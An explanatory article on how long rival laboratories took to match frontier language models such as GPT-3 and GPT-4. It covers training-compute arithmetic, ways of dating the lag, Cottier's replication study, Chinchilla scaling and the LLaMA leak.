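# How quickly rival laboratories matched frontier language models, and what the delay shows about secret methods

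## What it means to match a frontier model, and how the delay is counted

A frontier model is one of the most capable language models at a given date. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have had the leading models for most of the time since 2020, with Meta and several Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, Z.ai) behind them. When one laboratory releases the strongest model yet, a rival usually matches it within months. The lag is the time between the release and the match.

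The lag matters because it can help show what drives AI progress, a question the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky were debating in 2008. If progress depends on a few private insights, the lab that has them should stay ahead, whereas if it depends on public methods and computing power, any rival with enough money should catch up quickly. Using the lag as evidence for either view requires first defining what counts as the same level and which dates start and end the count.

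### How developers make a language model

A language model is a program that continues text. It runs on a neural network, a long sequence of simple arithmetic steps whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. An algorithm, rather than a programmer, sets the weights during training. It compares the network's output with the output the developer wanted and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error.

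*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes model development in stages, of which pretraining uses the most computing. Developers gather an immense quantity of text, remove duplicates and low-quality material, and split the rest into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The network predicts each token from the ones before it, and a training algorithm corrects the network's weights after each mistake. A run takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which reproduces grammar, facts and computer code well but may follow a question with more questions instead of answering it.

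Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. In fine-tuning, developers continue training the model on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own attempts and the training software rewards the better ones. Developers can judge the attempts by human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, use software to check whether the answer is right. Reinforcement learning also produces reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1-preview, in September 2024. According to Bengio and colleagues, earlier gains came mostly from larger models and more data, but recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use. A rival therefore increasingly has to copy these techniques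 as well as the scale and data.

Training produces a file of weights. A model is closed if its developer keeps this file and sells access through a website or programming interface, and open-weight if the developer posts the file for anyone to download. Even a downloaded file reveals only part of the recipe (the architecture, data, training objective and settings used to build the model), since it shows the architecture but not the training data.

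### Counting the arithmetic

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) in a training run. A short formula approximates it:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The approximation goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020). The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. To process a token, the network uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition. Training then works backwards through the network to calculate how each weight should change, which takes about four more operations per parameter.

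OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, gives 3.14 × 10^23 because the exact parameter count was 174.6 billion. A machine performing a thousand trillion operations per second would need about ten years to do that many. The figure leaves out the attention operation, which relates the tokens of a passage to one another, but this typically accounts for less than a tenth of the total.

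Many newer models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only a fraction of the parameters work on any given token, so N must count only those active parameters. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, lists a model named Trinity Large with 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active. With 17 trillion training tokens, its training compute comes to 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using the full 400 billion in the formula would overstate that figure about thirtyfold.

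Outsiders usually know neither N nor D for closed models, so Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, attaches a confidence label to its entries. It labels its figure of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, "confident" and its figure of 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-5 "speculative".

Two laboratories can use the same amount of compute to train models of different capability, in which case they differ in compute efficiency. A private technique, dataset or piece of know-how, which people in the industry call "secret sauce", would show up as an advantage in compute efficiency.

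### What counts as a match

In practice, matching a frontier model means reaching its score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. The tasks might be graduate-level science questions or programming problems whose solutions a computer can test.

Benchmark scores become less informative over time, though. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, treat every benchmark as the product of an era. Its creators make it hard enough to separate the models of the day, and developers then work on it until every model scores near the top and the benchmark no longer separates them. Grade-school word problems were a serious test in 2023, but two models that both solve nearly all of them may still differ widely in ability.

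Published questions are also a weaker test because they can end up in training data, and developers can practise on very similar tasks. *How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by nearly twice as long on private benchmarks as on public ones. The lag also depends on the skill being tested. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page puts it at four months overall but six to seven in cyber capabilities. A claim that a rival has matched a frontier model therefore needs to specify the capability. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), a mathematical study of when to release model weights, defines a rival as having caught up when it can use an adequate substitute for a specified capability. A model can be an adequate substitute for finding software vulnerabilities but a poor one for breaking into systems on its own.

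Scores are noisy, so Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and refits the scale many times on random resamples of the data. It counts an open-weight model as having plausibly caught up with an older leader if the open model comes out ahead in at least 5% of those refits. This generous rule produces the average lag of four months for early 2026. If the open model's central estimate has to be higher than the leader's, the same data give six months.

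### Routes to the same level

Rivals can arrive at the same score in quite different ways, and the routes differ in how much the rival has to know.

The least demanding way to match a frontier model is through open publication. The original developer, or another laboratory that has built an equivalent, posts the weights, and everyone else can download them without knowing how to train a model.

Replication requires much more, because the rival must train a new model from scratch to the same design and performance, usually with the leader's papers as a guide. It is rarer than one might expect. A laboratory that can replicate a model generally prefers to change something, because a larger model, or one for another language, makes a better product and a better paper than a copy. This incremental research requires about the same skills as replication.

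Independent discovery is when two laboratories reach the same idea without copying each other, often because both have read the same earlier work. Both may have kept the idea secret, but the secrecy gave them little advantage.

Distillation means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model (the teacher). The student can gain an ability this way even if its developer never learns how the teacher's developer produced it. Some people use the word more loosely. The blogger scaling01 (2026) argues in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that a laboratory is arguably distilling even if it only uses the stronger model to grade its own model's answers.

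Commey adds theft, leaks and access bought through intermediaries. Rivals also do a good deal of guessing. Cloutier and colleagues describe a recurring pattern in which a leader releases something new and the others work out from the outside what the advance was, then rebuild it. Even if the leader publishes nothing, rivals learn from the release that the advance is possible and roughly where to look.

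Several of these routes are usually open at once, and Commey's model shows what follows for the lag. The time to a match is the time of whichever route finishes first:

T = min(T₁, T₂, …)

If each route has a constant chance of succeeding each month, independent of the others, those chances add up. Suppose independent development alone would take 24 months on average and distillation alone 12. With both under way, the average wait is 1 / (1/24 + 1/12) = 8 months, shorter than either. No real laboratory meets these simplifying assumptions, but even without them, an observed lag is the time taken by the fastest route, and the lag alone does not identify that route.

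Within a single route, however, a rival that needs chips, data and a method, and pursues them in parallel, has to wait for whichever takes longest. A long lag may therefore mean that the company knew the method all along but was waiting for chips.

### When the clock starts and stops

The length of the delay depends on which date is used for the leader's model. Its developer finishes training it, lets employees use it, announces it and opens access to it, sometimes many months apart. Cloutier and colleagues count 218 days between the end of GPT-4's training and its release. A rival that matched GPT-4 one year after its release was therefore about nineteen months behind, counting from the end of training.

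The gap between announcement and access can make the delay just as hard to count. Epoch AI dates the publication of o3, a later OpenAI reasoning model, to 20 December 2024 and its release to 16 April 2025. That gap of 117 days is about as long as the average lag Epoch AI measured for open-weight models in early 2026.

Analysts mostly use public dates because these are available for every model. Anthropic's employees had access to a version of its model Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it on 7 April. scaling01 knew this but still counted from April, since nobody outside the other laboratories knows when their models went into internal use. This is a sensible choice for a comparison, but if the leader holds back finished models for longer than the follower does, every lag between public dates comes out too short. scaling01 guesses that more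 thorough safety testing at American laboratories could add another month to their lead over the Chinese ones. Cloutier and colleagues point out that such delays are not new, citing GPT-4 as an example. This supports comparing one year with another, since a steady delay roughly cancels out, but the individual lags could still be too short.

The end of the delay is no easier to date than the start. The count can stop when the follower announces a model, opens a service, or posts the weights. Commey also separates the date the weights appear from the date a particular actor can use them. For Kimi K3, the 2.8-trillion-parameter model that Moonshot announced in July 2026, those dates can be far apart, because the weights are of little use to anyone without the hardware to run them.

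How to count the delay depends on the question. For customers, the day of access matters. For studying secret methods, the natural starting point is the day the leader had a working model, because by then it demonstrably had whatever the others lacked. For measuring how fast rivals can copy a model, the announcement is a fairer start, because they can hardly begin imitating it before they hear of it.

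### Looking back and looking forward

Even when all the dates are settled, there are still two lags. In an invented example, a leader releases a model that scores 70 in June and one that scores 80 the following January. A follower reaches 70 in December, six months after the leader, and 80 the next November, ten months after the leader.

A follower's delay can be measured backward or forward. The backward-looking lag is the time since the leader reached the follower's current level. If the follower's best model scores 70 in January and the leader reached 70 the previous June, this lag is seven months. The forward-looking lag is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. If the leader scores 80 in January and the follower gets there in November, this lag is ten months. scaling01 notes that people who speak of "the gap" usually mean the backward-looking lag, since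 the forward-looking one can only be forecast.

Even when a follower has caught up, the lag can be recorded under either the leader's date or the follower's. DeepSeek's open-weight reasoning model R1 appeared on 20 January 2025 and crossed several of the score thresholds that o1-preview had crossed on 12 September 2024, a lag of 4.3 months. *How far behind are open models?* records this lag under January, the follower's date, which avoids a bias. Under the leader's date, the most recent entries could include only advances that had already been matched, so the gap would seem to shrink towards the present whether or not it really was shrinking.

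Scores also jump from one model release to the next, so a follower rarely matches one of the leader's earlier scores exactly. If the follower in the example had released a model scoring 75 in March, the delay would be between two and nine months, because the leader had scored 70 nine months earlier and 80 two months earlier. One can report that range or, as scaling01 prefers, fit smooth trend lines to both series and measure the distance between them. The trend lines give one steady figure, but they smooth out sudden jumps, including any that a real breakthrough would cause.

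The backward-looking lag also fails to capture a new advance by the leader. Suppose the leader in the example releases a model in February that scores 95, using a method nobody else has. The follower is still at 70, which the leader reached in June, so the backward-looking lag goes from seven months to eight, as it would have without the new model. The forward-looking lag, however, may have grown to years.

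## GPT-3, 2020 to 2022

OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper on 28 May 2020. The model had more than a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2, the company's previous language model. OpenAI kept the weights private and offered access only through its own service, but the paper gave the architecture and training settings, so a rival with enough chips immediately had most of the information needed to copy the model. DeepMind had a better model seven months later. Meta, the first company to set out to copy GPT-3 and succeed, took 23 months. Much of the difference comes from the companies' different goals and from which dates are used to measure the delay.

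### The models that followed

The paper drew little notice at first. OpenAI's staff had worded it to avoid hype and skipped their usual blog post. Public interest jumped in mid-July 2020, when early users posted examples of GPT-3 writing working code. That same month, a group of mostly software engineers and hobbyists founded EleutherAI to build a GPT-3 that anyone could use and study.

DeepMind, then separate from Google's own AI teams, moved faster. It trained a model called Gopher in November and December 2020 but did not disclose it until a year later. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) describes a larger version of GPT-3's basic design, with 280 billion parameters instead of 175 billion. DeepMind trained Gopher on the same number of tokens as GPT-3, 300 billion, but made two modest changes to the architecture and assembled its own collection of web pages,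 books, news and code. The 6 × N × D formula gives about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, or 1.6 times GPT-3's training compute.

Gopher beat the best published language-model result on 100 of the 124 tasks where Rae and colleagues could make a comparison. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, it scored 60.0% against GPT-3's 43.9%. The gains were much smaller in mathematics, logic and common sense.

By then several other companies had announced models larger than GPT-3, as the table shows.

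| Model | Developer | Parameters | Made public | Weights in late 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion | May 2020 | Closed |
| HyperClova | Naver (South Korea) | 204 billion | May 2021 | Closed |
| Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 Labs (Israel) | 178 billion | August 2021 | Closed |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and NVIDIA | 530 billion | October 2021 | Closed |
| Yuan 1.0 | Inspur (China) | 245 billion | October 2021 | Closed |
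| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 billion | December 2021 | Closed |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu (China) | 260 billion | December 2021 | Closed |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI | 20 billion | February 2022 | Open |
| PaLM | Google | 540 billion | April 2022 | Closed |
| OPT-175B | Meta | 175 billion | May 2022 | Researchers, on request |
| BLOOM | BigScience | 176 billion | July 2022 | Open |
| GLM-130B | Tsinghua University | 130 billion | August 2022 | On request |

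EleutherAI never reached GPT-3's size. It began on chips that Google lent to researchers free of charge, which were not enough, and then moved to hardware donated by CoreWeave, a cloud company that wanted someone to test its new machines. The result had about a ninth of GPT-3's parameters and used about 30% of its training compute. Even so, Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022), in *GPT-NeoX-20B*, could describe it as the largest dense model with public weights that they knew of. (In a dense model every parameter works on every token.)

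Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) write in *OPT* that their main goal for Meta's OPT-175B was to replicate GPT-3, because outside researchers could not study models whose weights they could not see. BigScience, a large open collaboration led by the AI company Hugging Face, built BLOOM for a similar reason and let anyone download it. French state research agencies paid for about €3 million of computing for BLOOM. Zhipu.AI, now called Z.ai, provided the computing for GLM-130B, a model in Chinese and English.

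### Seven months and 23 months

The best evidence on these delays is Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, which Ben Cottier finished in December 2022 after about 500 hours of work and exchanges with about 30 experts. He calls a model GPT-3-like if it is dense, learned to predict text, and used at least 10^23 FLOP of training compute, about a third of GPT-3's total. He wrote case studies of nine models, including GPT-3 itself. Seven met the definition, and the other two, GPT-NeoX-20B and the Chinese model PanGu-alpha, were clearly weaker. PanGu-alpha had more parameters than GPT-3 but far too little training. A wider search up to September 2022 found 13 GPT-3-like models in all.

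Both periods start with the GPT-3 paper: Cottier's seven months end when Gopher finished training, and the 23 months end with the OPT paper.

The longer figure is uncertain because OPT-175B only just met Cottier's definition of a replication, which required an identical architecture and benchmark performance within 2% of the original. OPT-175B was about 2% worse on average over 14 benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues found that when prompts contained no worked examples, it roughly matched GPT-3 on ten tasks and did worse on three. When prompts included examples, its average score was lower than GPT-3's. Differences in testing may explain some of this gap, because when they ran one benchmark on GPT-3 through OpenAI's service, they could not reproduce OpenAI's published score. Cottier has since written that he would probably no longer class OPT-175B as a successful replication. By that standard,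 he knew of no deliberate copy that had succeeded by the end of 2022. The closest was GLM-130B, a new design that appeared 26 months after the GPT-3 paper. After a brief look, he judged it probably better than GPT-3.

In another respect, 23 months overstates the time rivals needed to match GPT-3. Nine GPT-3-like models appeared between GPT-3 and OPT-175B, but their developers all changed something, such as making the model bigger, training it in Korean or Chinese, or giving it a larger vocabulary. Most of these developers could probably have copied GPT-3 if they had wanted to, so a fair number of companies could have reached its level well before May 2022. It took two years for a company with the means to build a replica to want one and publish it.

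### What the copy cost

Cottier also estimated what each project needed. The ranges in the table are his 90% intervals.

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| All compute, including trials | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
| Project start to trained model | 92 days | 78 days |

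Hardware explains most of the sevenfold fall in the cost of the final run. OpenAI had used NVIDIA's V100 chip, while Meta used its successor, the A100, which was up to six times as efficient for this work and cost about the same to rent. Any laboratory that waited could make this saving, regardless of what it knew about OpenAI's methods.

The second row does not show whether OpenAI's paper spared Meta some of the trial and error that OpenAI went through, because Cottier had no accounts of either company's experiments and applied the same assumed multiplier, between two and five, to both final runs. Zhang and colleagues put the multiplier for OPT-175B at roughly two, counting side experiments, smaller models and downtime, but it can be much higher in other projects. Meta AI's announcement of the model, *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B*, mentions cases in which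 experiments took ten times the resources of the final run.

### Chips, engineers and conviction

Cottier concludes that limited access to compute held developers back the most, followed by limited engineering talent, and that data and ideas were much smaller obstacles. He estimates that a typical project spent 16 times as much on compute as on salaries (interval 3 to 81), and that GPT-3's raw training text would have cost well under a million dollars to gather. He is 85% confident that every publicly known GPT-3-like model of those two years came from a company with more than $10 million in capital and a serious machine-learning effort, or from a partnership with one.

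Salaries are a poor measure of how scarce skilled people are, as he acknowledges. His more useful approach treats skill and money as partly interchangeable. A project's compute budget is:

B = Q × c × K × D / U

Here Q is the compute for the final run and c is the list price per operation on chips working at full speed. K is the multiplier for experiments and failed runs, D is the fraction of the list price that the developer pays, and U is the fraction of the chips' theoretical speed that its software achieves. Q × c is about $0.8 million for GPT-3's training compute on A100 chips. A top laboratory might need only twice the compute of the final run (K = 2), pay 30% of the list price because it owns its chips, and reach half the theoretical speed. Its budget is then about $1 million. A less experienced team that has K = 5, pays 63% of the list price to rent chips, and reaches 30% of the theoretical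 speed needs nearly $9 million for the same model. Skill (K and U) accounts for roughly a factor of four in that ninefold difference, and owning the chips (D) accounts for a factor of two.

The values are illustrative, but they show that money and expertise are hard to rank because a team short of one can often make up for it with the other. Cottier's rounder figures are $2 million for one of the top three to seven laboratories and $10 million for about four people with two years of relevant experience between them.

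EleutherAI should be a good test of the ranking, since it had some talent and very little money. Sid Black, who contributed the most to GPT-NeoX-20B, told Cottier that the group could probably have replicated GPT-3 if CoreWeave had offered more chips. Black later put the chance that they had the necessary skill at 40–50%, which Cottier thought optimistic. But an EleutherAI member has replied that the group could have built a full-size model and chose not to. If so, it stopped at 20 billion parameters because its priorities changed, which would remove one of the clearest examples of compute holding a developer back. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and both come from people with a stake in how capable the group looks.

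Published methods helped the followers modestly. Cottier estimates that the settings in a paper like GPT-3's reduce the compute needed to copy the model by 8% (interval 1–20%). OpenAI did not publish its training code, which he thinks added about two months to EleutherAI's work and about two weeks to Meta's. NVIDIA provided much of what was missing with Megatron-LM, free software for spreading the training of one model over many chips. Meta, AI21 Labs, EleutherAI and BigScience used it.

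DeepMind and Google already had the chips, engineers and data they needed to match GPT-3, but in Cottier's account they had not realized how useful such a model would be or how predictable the gains from scale were. Geoffrey Irving, who moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019, told Cottier that DeepMind had begun to scale up language models soon after he arrived, but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". Google was paying less attention and took an estimated 18 months to surpass GPT-3, with PaLM. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, said that Google clearly had the resources to build such a model even before OpenAI did, but might not have made it a priority.

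These are only a few recollections, and outsiders cannot know what either company was planning in 2020. Still, they suggest that ideas were a minor obstacle only after GPT-3 became public. Before that, two of the richest laboratories seem to have lacked mainly the confidence that scale would work. OpenAI could hardly have kept that advantage while selling access to the model, because anyone who tried GPT-3 could see that scale had worked.

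### What the engineers had to know

Meta's project shows in unusual detail the know-how that papers leave out. Zhang and colleagues largely copied GPT-3's published settings, partly to reduce the risk of a failed run. They trained on 992 A100 chips, each performing up to 147 trillion operations per second. At that speed, the computation used to train GPT-3 would take about 25 days.

The run took two months, from 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022. According to *OPT-175B*, a web page of notes on the project, training was running for only 52% to 59% of that time. Because of hardware failures, the team restarted training manually at least 35 times and swapped out more than 100 machines. For each restart, the engineers paused training, ran tests to find the faulty machine, removed it, and resumed from the last saved copy of the model. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the system also restarted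 itself more than 70 times.

Training also became unstable. The model's prediction error normally falls during training, but at times it shot up and did not recover. The engineers found that they could rescue the run by going back to an earlier saved copy and lowering the learning rate, which controls how far each step shifts the weights. The failures tended to coincide with a collapse in a scaling factor used for low-precision arithmetic and a surge in the size of the signals in the network's last layer. The engineers therefore chose restart points where the scaling factor was still healthy and after which the signals shrank.

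Other fixes were guesses, and some failed. Early in the run the team lowered a cap on the size of the weight updates, which helped. They also tried a simpler training algorithm, but progress stalled and they switched back. Before the main run, they had removed parts of the Pile, EleutherAI's public dataset, because tests on a model with 1.3 billion parameters suggested this text made training less stable. Small-scale results have limits when applied to a large model, though, and an abstract for a talk on the project at the engineering conference @Scale lists those limits among its topics.

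Meta published the team's logbook, 114 pages in which the engineers on call recorded what broke and what they tried. Zhang and colleagues suggest that such details rarely reach a paper because a developer who wanted to check whether a change in the middle of a run helped would have to repeat much of the run without it, at great expense. A team can therefore finish a model without being sure which of its changes mattered. The developers of BLOOM and GLM-130B also struggled with sudden jumps in the error, so the problem was not limited to Meta's machines.

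This is private know-how, and a newcomer without it could waste millions of dollars. But lacking it did not delay Meta for long. A core team of eleven people worked through the problems in about eleven weeks, helped by Meta's experience with dense models of up to 13 billion parameters and mixture-of-experts models of up to 1.1 trillion.

### How unpublished models distort the lag

Cottier's seven-month lag runs from GPT-3's publication to the end of Gopher's training. The lag is at least twice as long if the same event is used for both models. Cottier's best guess, made with low confidence, is that GPT-3 finished training in October 2019, 14 months before Gopher did in December 2020. Gopher's paper came out 18 months after GPT-3's.

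Cottier estimates that OpenAI could have published GPT-3 four months sooner and DeepMind could have published Gopher nine months sooner, and he thinks both waited partly to keep a powerful model from spreading. By these estimates, the gap between the papers would have been 18 + 4 − 9 = 13 months without the delays. The delays therefore made DeepMind look five months slower than it was.

A forecasting contest shows how far the public record could fall behind unpublished work. In September 2021, forecasters competing for prizes predicted that the best MMLU score would be 57.1% in June 2022 and 63.4% in June 2023. Gopher scored 60.0%, between the two predictions, and DeepMind had finished training it nine months before the forecast.

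Most of Meta's 23-month lag passed before it started work on a copy, although chips and public software were improving during that time. If the project took 78 days and ended on 6 January 2022, it began in October 2021, about 17 months after the GPT-3 paper. Meta published the model nearly four months after finishing it.

Models that never became public are missing. One commenter on Cottier's study guessed that Anthropic, whose founders included people who had made GPT-3, had matched it internally by mid-2021. Nothing in the public record would show this. Cottier warns in the study's database that the data are incomplete and do not always come from the most reliable sources.

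### If OpenAI had published nothing

OpenAI's scaling-laws paper of January 2020 showed that performance improves predictably with scale. Cottier also estimates that if OpenAI had published neither this paper nor GPT-3, another developer would have found either the scaling laws or a model with GPT-3's abilities after about six months, with a 90% interval of one to 18 months.

He started from how early GPT-3 seemed to have arrived. The average trend in training compute pointed to a model of its size 25 months later than the real date. Allowing for the fact that leading models often run well ahead of the average cut this to two months. A researcher at an AI safety laboratory guessed that GPT-3 had pushed other groups in this direction about a year early. Cottier gave these figures weights of 30%, 50% and 20%:

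0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 ≈ 11 months

He then lowered the result to six, partly because interest in large language models had been growing since 2018 and partly because Turc had found GPT-3 impressive as engineering but not surprising. This final adjustment is a judgement call, and the interval is suitably wide.

Some evidence suggests less than six months, and some suggests more. DeepMind was already scaling up its models when GPT-3 came out. OpenAI had worried that another laboratory might publish first, and one employee described the wait before publication as agonising. But nobody announced a comparable model until HyperClova, a year after the GPT-3 paper. Projects to build such models took about three months, so most probably began only after their developers had seen what GPT-3 could do.

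If Cottier's dates are right, OpenAI had GPT-3 for seven months before it published. Waiting another six months would have given the company a private lead of about 13 months, based on little more than knowing that a very large training run was worth the money.

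## GPT-4 and the LLaMA family, 2023 to 2024

Meta announced LLaMA, a fairly small model, on 24 February 2023 and explained in detail how it had built it. Less than three weeks later, in March, OpenAI announced GPT-4, the strongest language model of its day by a wide margin, and disclosed almost nothing about how it worked. Google announced a rival nine months after GPT-4, and Meta released an open-weight one after sixteen months, using a recipe that had changed little since LLaMA.

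### A better GPT-3 for a quarter of the compute

*LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) describes four models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, trained only on publicly available data. The 13-billion-parameter model beat GPT-3, which is 13 times as large, on most benchmarks. It scored 46.9% on MMLU against GPT-3's 43.9%, and 78.1% against 60.5% on a set of yes-or-no reading questions. GPT-3 led by about one point on one test of everyday physical reasoning and one of elementary science.

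LLaMA-13B trained on one trillion tokens, so the usual formula gives its training compute as:

6 × 13 billion × 1 trillion = 7.8 × 10^22 FLOP

Less than three years after the GPT-3 paper, published methods and public data were enough to train a slightly better model with a quarter of GPT-3's 3.14 × 10^23 floating-point operations.

LLaMA is a transformer, the design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that GPT-3 also uses. A transformer is a stack of near-identical layers, in each of which an attention step lets every token draw on the tokens before it and a feed-forward step then processes each token separately. Touvron and colleagues made three changes to the 2017 design and named the earlier model that inspired each one. LLaMA rescales the numbers going into each step, as GPT-3 does, which makes training more stable. Its feed-forward step uses a different mathematical function,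 taken from Google's PaLM. It marks each token's position by rotating the numbers that represent the token, a method taken from EleutherAI's models.

Two-thirds of the training text came from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. The team removed duplicate lines, pages in languages other than English, and text that a simple language model scored as low quality. They also trained a classifier to distinguish pages that Wikipedia cites as references from pages picked at random, and discarded those that did not resemble references. Another 15% came from C4, a public dataset that other researchers had already cleaned. Computer code, Wikipedia, books, scientific papers and question-and-answer sites made up the rest. The full collection came to about 1.4 trillion tokens, and the two larger models trained on all of it.

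Relying on public data may have lowered LLaMA's score on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. LLaMA-65B scored 63.4%, behind DeepMind's Chinchilla (67.5%) and PaLM (69.3%). Touvron and colleagues suspect that books explain the gap, since they had only 177 gigabytes of books and papers while the other developers had up to two terabytes. If they are right, private data raised the other models' scores by a few points.

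Meta trained LLaMA with AdamW, an algorithm that adjusts the step size for each weight according to the size of its recent gradients. The learning rate rose over the first 2,000 steps, then fell gradually to a tenth of its peak, and a cap limited the size of each update. Most of these settings match those OpenAI had published for GPT-3.

Training the largest model took about 21 days on 2,048 of NVIDIA's A100 chips. The team estimated that the whole project, including experiments, used 2,638 megawatt-hours of electricity, 3.4 times the 777 used by the four final training runs. That ratio is within the range Cottier had assumed for GPT-3 and OPT-175B.

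### How to divide a compute budget

The remaining part of the recipe is how large a model to train and on how much text. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot. OpenAI's 2020 paper "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" recommended using most of any increase in compute to make the model larger. With ten times the compute, the model should become 5.5 times larger and the training text only 1.8 times longer. GPT-3 and most of its early rivals trained on about 300 billion tokens, whatever their size.

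Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind showed in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that this was a mistake. They trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. In one set of experiments, they fixed the compute budget and varied the size of the model. Models of intermediate size did best, because very small ones had too few parameters and very large ones used up the budget before they had been trained on enough text. The team repeated this for nine budgets and found how the best size grows with compute.

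They also fitted a formula to the results:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the model's prediction error at the end of training. E is the error that even a perfect model would make, because text is not completely predictable. The second term shrinks as the model gets more parameters, and the third shrinks as it sees more tokens. A, B, α and β are constants that the researchers estimated from their runs. The best split of a compute budget is the one where shifting compute between parameters and tokens no longer reduces L. Since α and β are similar, parameters and tokens should grow in about equal proportion.

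Part of the earlier error came from the learning rate schedule. OpenAI had used the same schedule for all its runs, set for 130 billion tokens, and had taken some of its measurements partway through. At that point the learning rate is still high, so the model is worse than it would be at the end of a shorter run with its own schedule. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, this helped make model size look more important than data.

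Their results imply a rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter. Putting D = 20N into the compute formula gives:

C ≈ 6 × N × 20N = 120 × N²

Gopher's training used 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP by the team's more detailed count. Under the rule, the best use of that compute was a model with about 69 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, a quarter of Gopher's size and nearly five times its text. DeepMind tested the prediction by training Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU to Gopher's 60.0%, and did worse than Gopher on only four of 62 tasks in a broader test. The comparison covers only one pair of large runs, and the team had also switched to AdamW and changed the vocabulary, but the improvement was large. By the same rule, GPT-3's compute would have been enough to train a better model with about 51 billion parameters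 on a trillion tokens.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the rule gives the lowest training error for a fixed training budget and does not account for the cost of running the model afterwards. For LLaMA-13B's budget, it would suggest about 25 billion parameters and 510 billion tokens. Touvron and colleagues trained a smaller model for longer, at 77 tokens per parameter, because a small model is cheaper to use. Theirs could run on a single chip. They could probably have beaten GPT-3 with even less training compute if that had been their only aim.

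Chinchilla's rule is the closest thing in the recipe to a single insight that made each unit of compute more effective. DeepMind published it in March 2022, and Meta had built a family of models around it within a year.

### The leak and the "no moat" memo

Meta planned to give LLaMA's weights only to researchers who applied for them. On 3 March 2023, a week after it started taking requests, someone posted the files on the forum 4chan, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate* (Guzman, 2023) reported that the leak revived an argument over whether laboratories should publish their models. The leak also gave hobbyists their first really capable model. By 18 March one programmer had LLaMA running at a usable speed on an Apple laptop, and a Stanford team had released Alpaca, a version trained to follow instructions.

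This worried Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google. In early April he posted a document on Google's internal servers, and it spread quickly among staff, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google and OpenAI struggling to keep up with open-source AI* (2023). SemiAnalysis published it on 4 May. The title, "We Have No Moat", uses the investor Warren Buffett's term for a lasting advantage that protects a business from competitors (Fortune, 2023).

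Sernau wrote that Google had "no secret sauce". Its researchers regularly left for other companies, so he assumed that rivals knew everything Google knew. He also thought volunteers were improving models faster than Google could. They used a method called LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional numbers, often for about $100. Many such improvements could be stacked on the same model. Google lost much of its earlier improvement whenever it trained a giant model from scratch. He concluded that Google should publish some of its models and learn from the volunteers.

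Willison (2023), in *Leaked Google document*, called the leaked Google memo the most interesting thing he had read about language models in some time. Patel and Ahmad (2023), who published the text as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, added a note that they and other researchers they had asked disagreed with it. Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, later said in an interview that he believed the memo was real but did not accept its conclusions.

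The memo's claim that departing employees take knowledge with them is plausible, and events over the next year fit it well. Its claim that volunteers were about to overtake the big laboratories was wrong. Sernau described the volunteers' best models as already largely indistinguishable from ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. But Cloutier and colleagues re-tested old models in 2026 and found a large gap. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, scored 75.7, while Llama 2, which Meta released two months after the memo appeared, scored 39.9. Cheap fine-tuning had taught the volunteers' models to imitate ChatGPT's style, which impressed people in short conversations, but it had added much less knowledge or skill. Most of these models also depended on weights that Meta had trained on 2,048 expensive chips.

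### What OpenAI kept back

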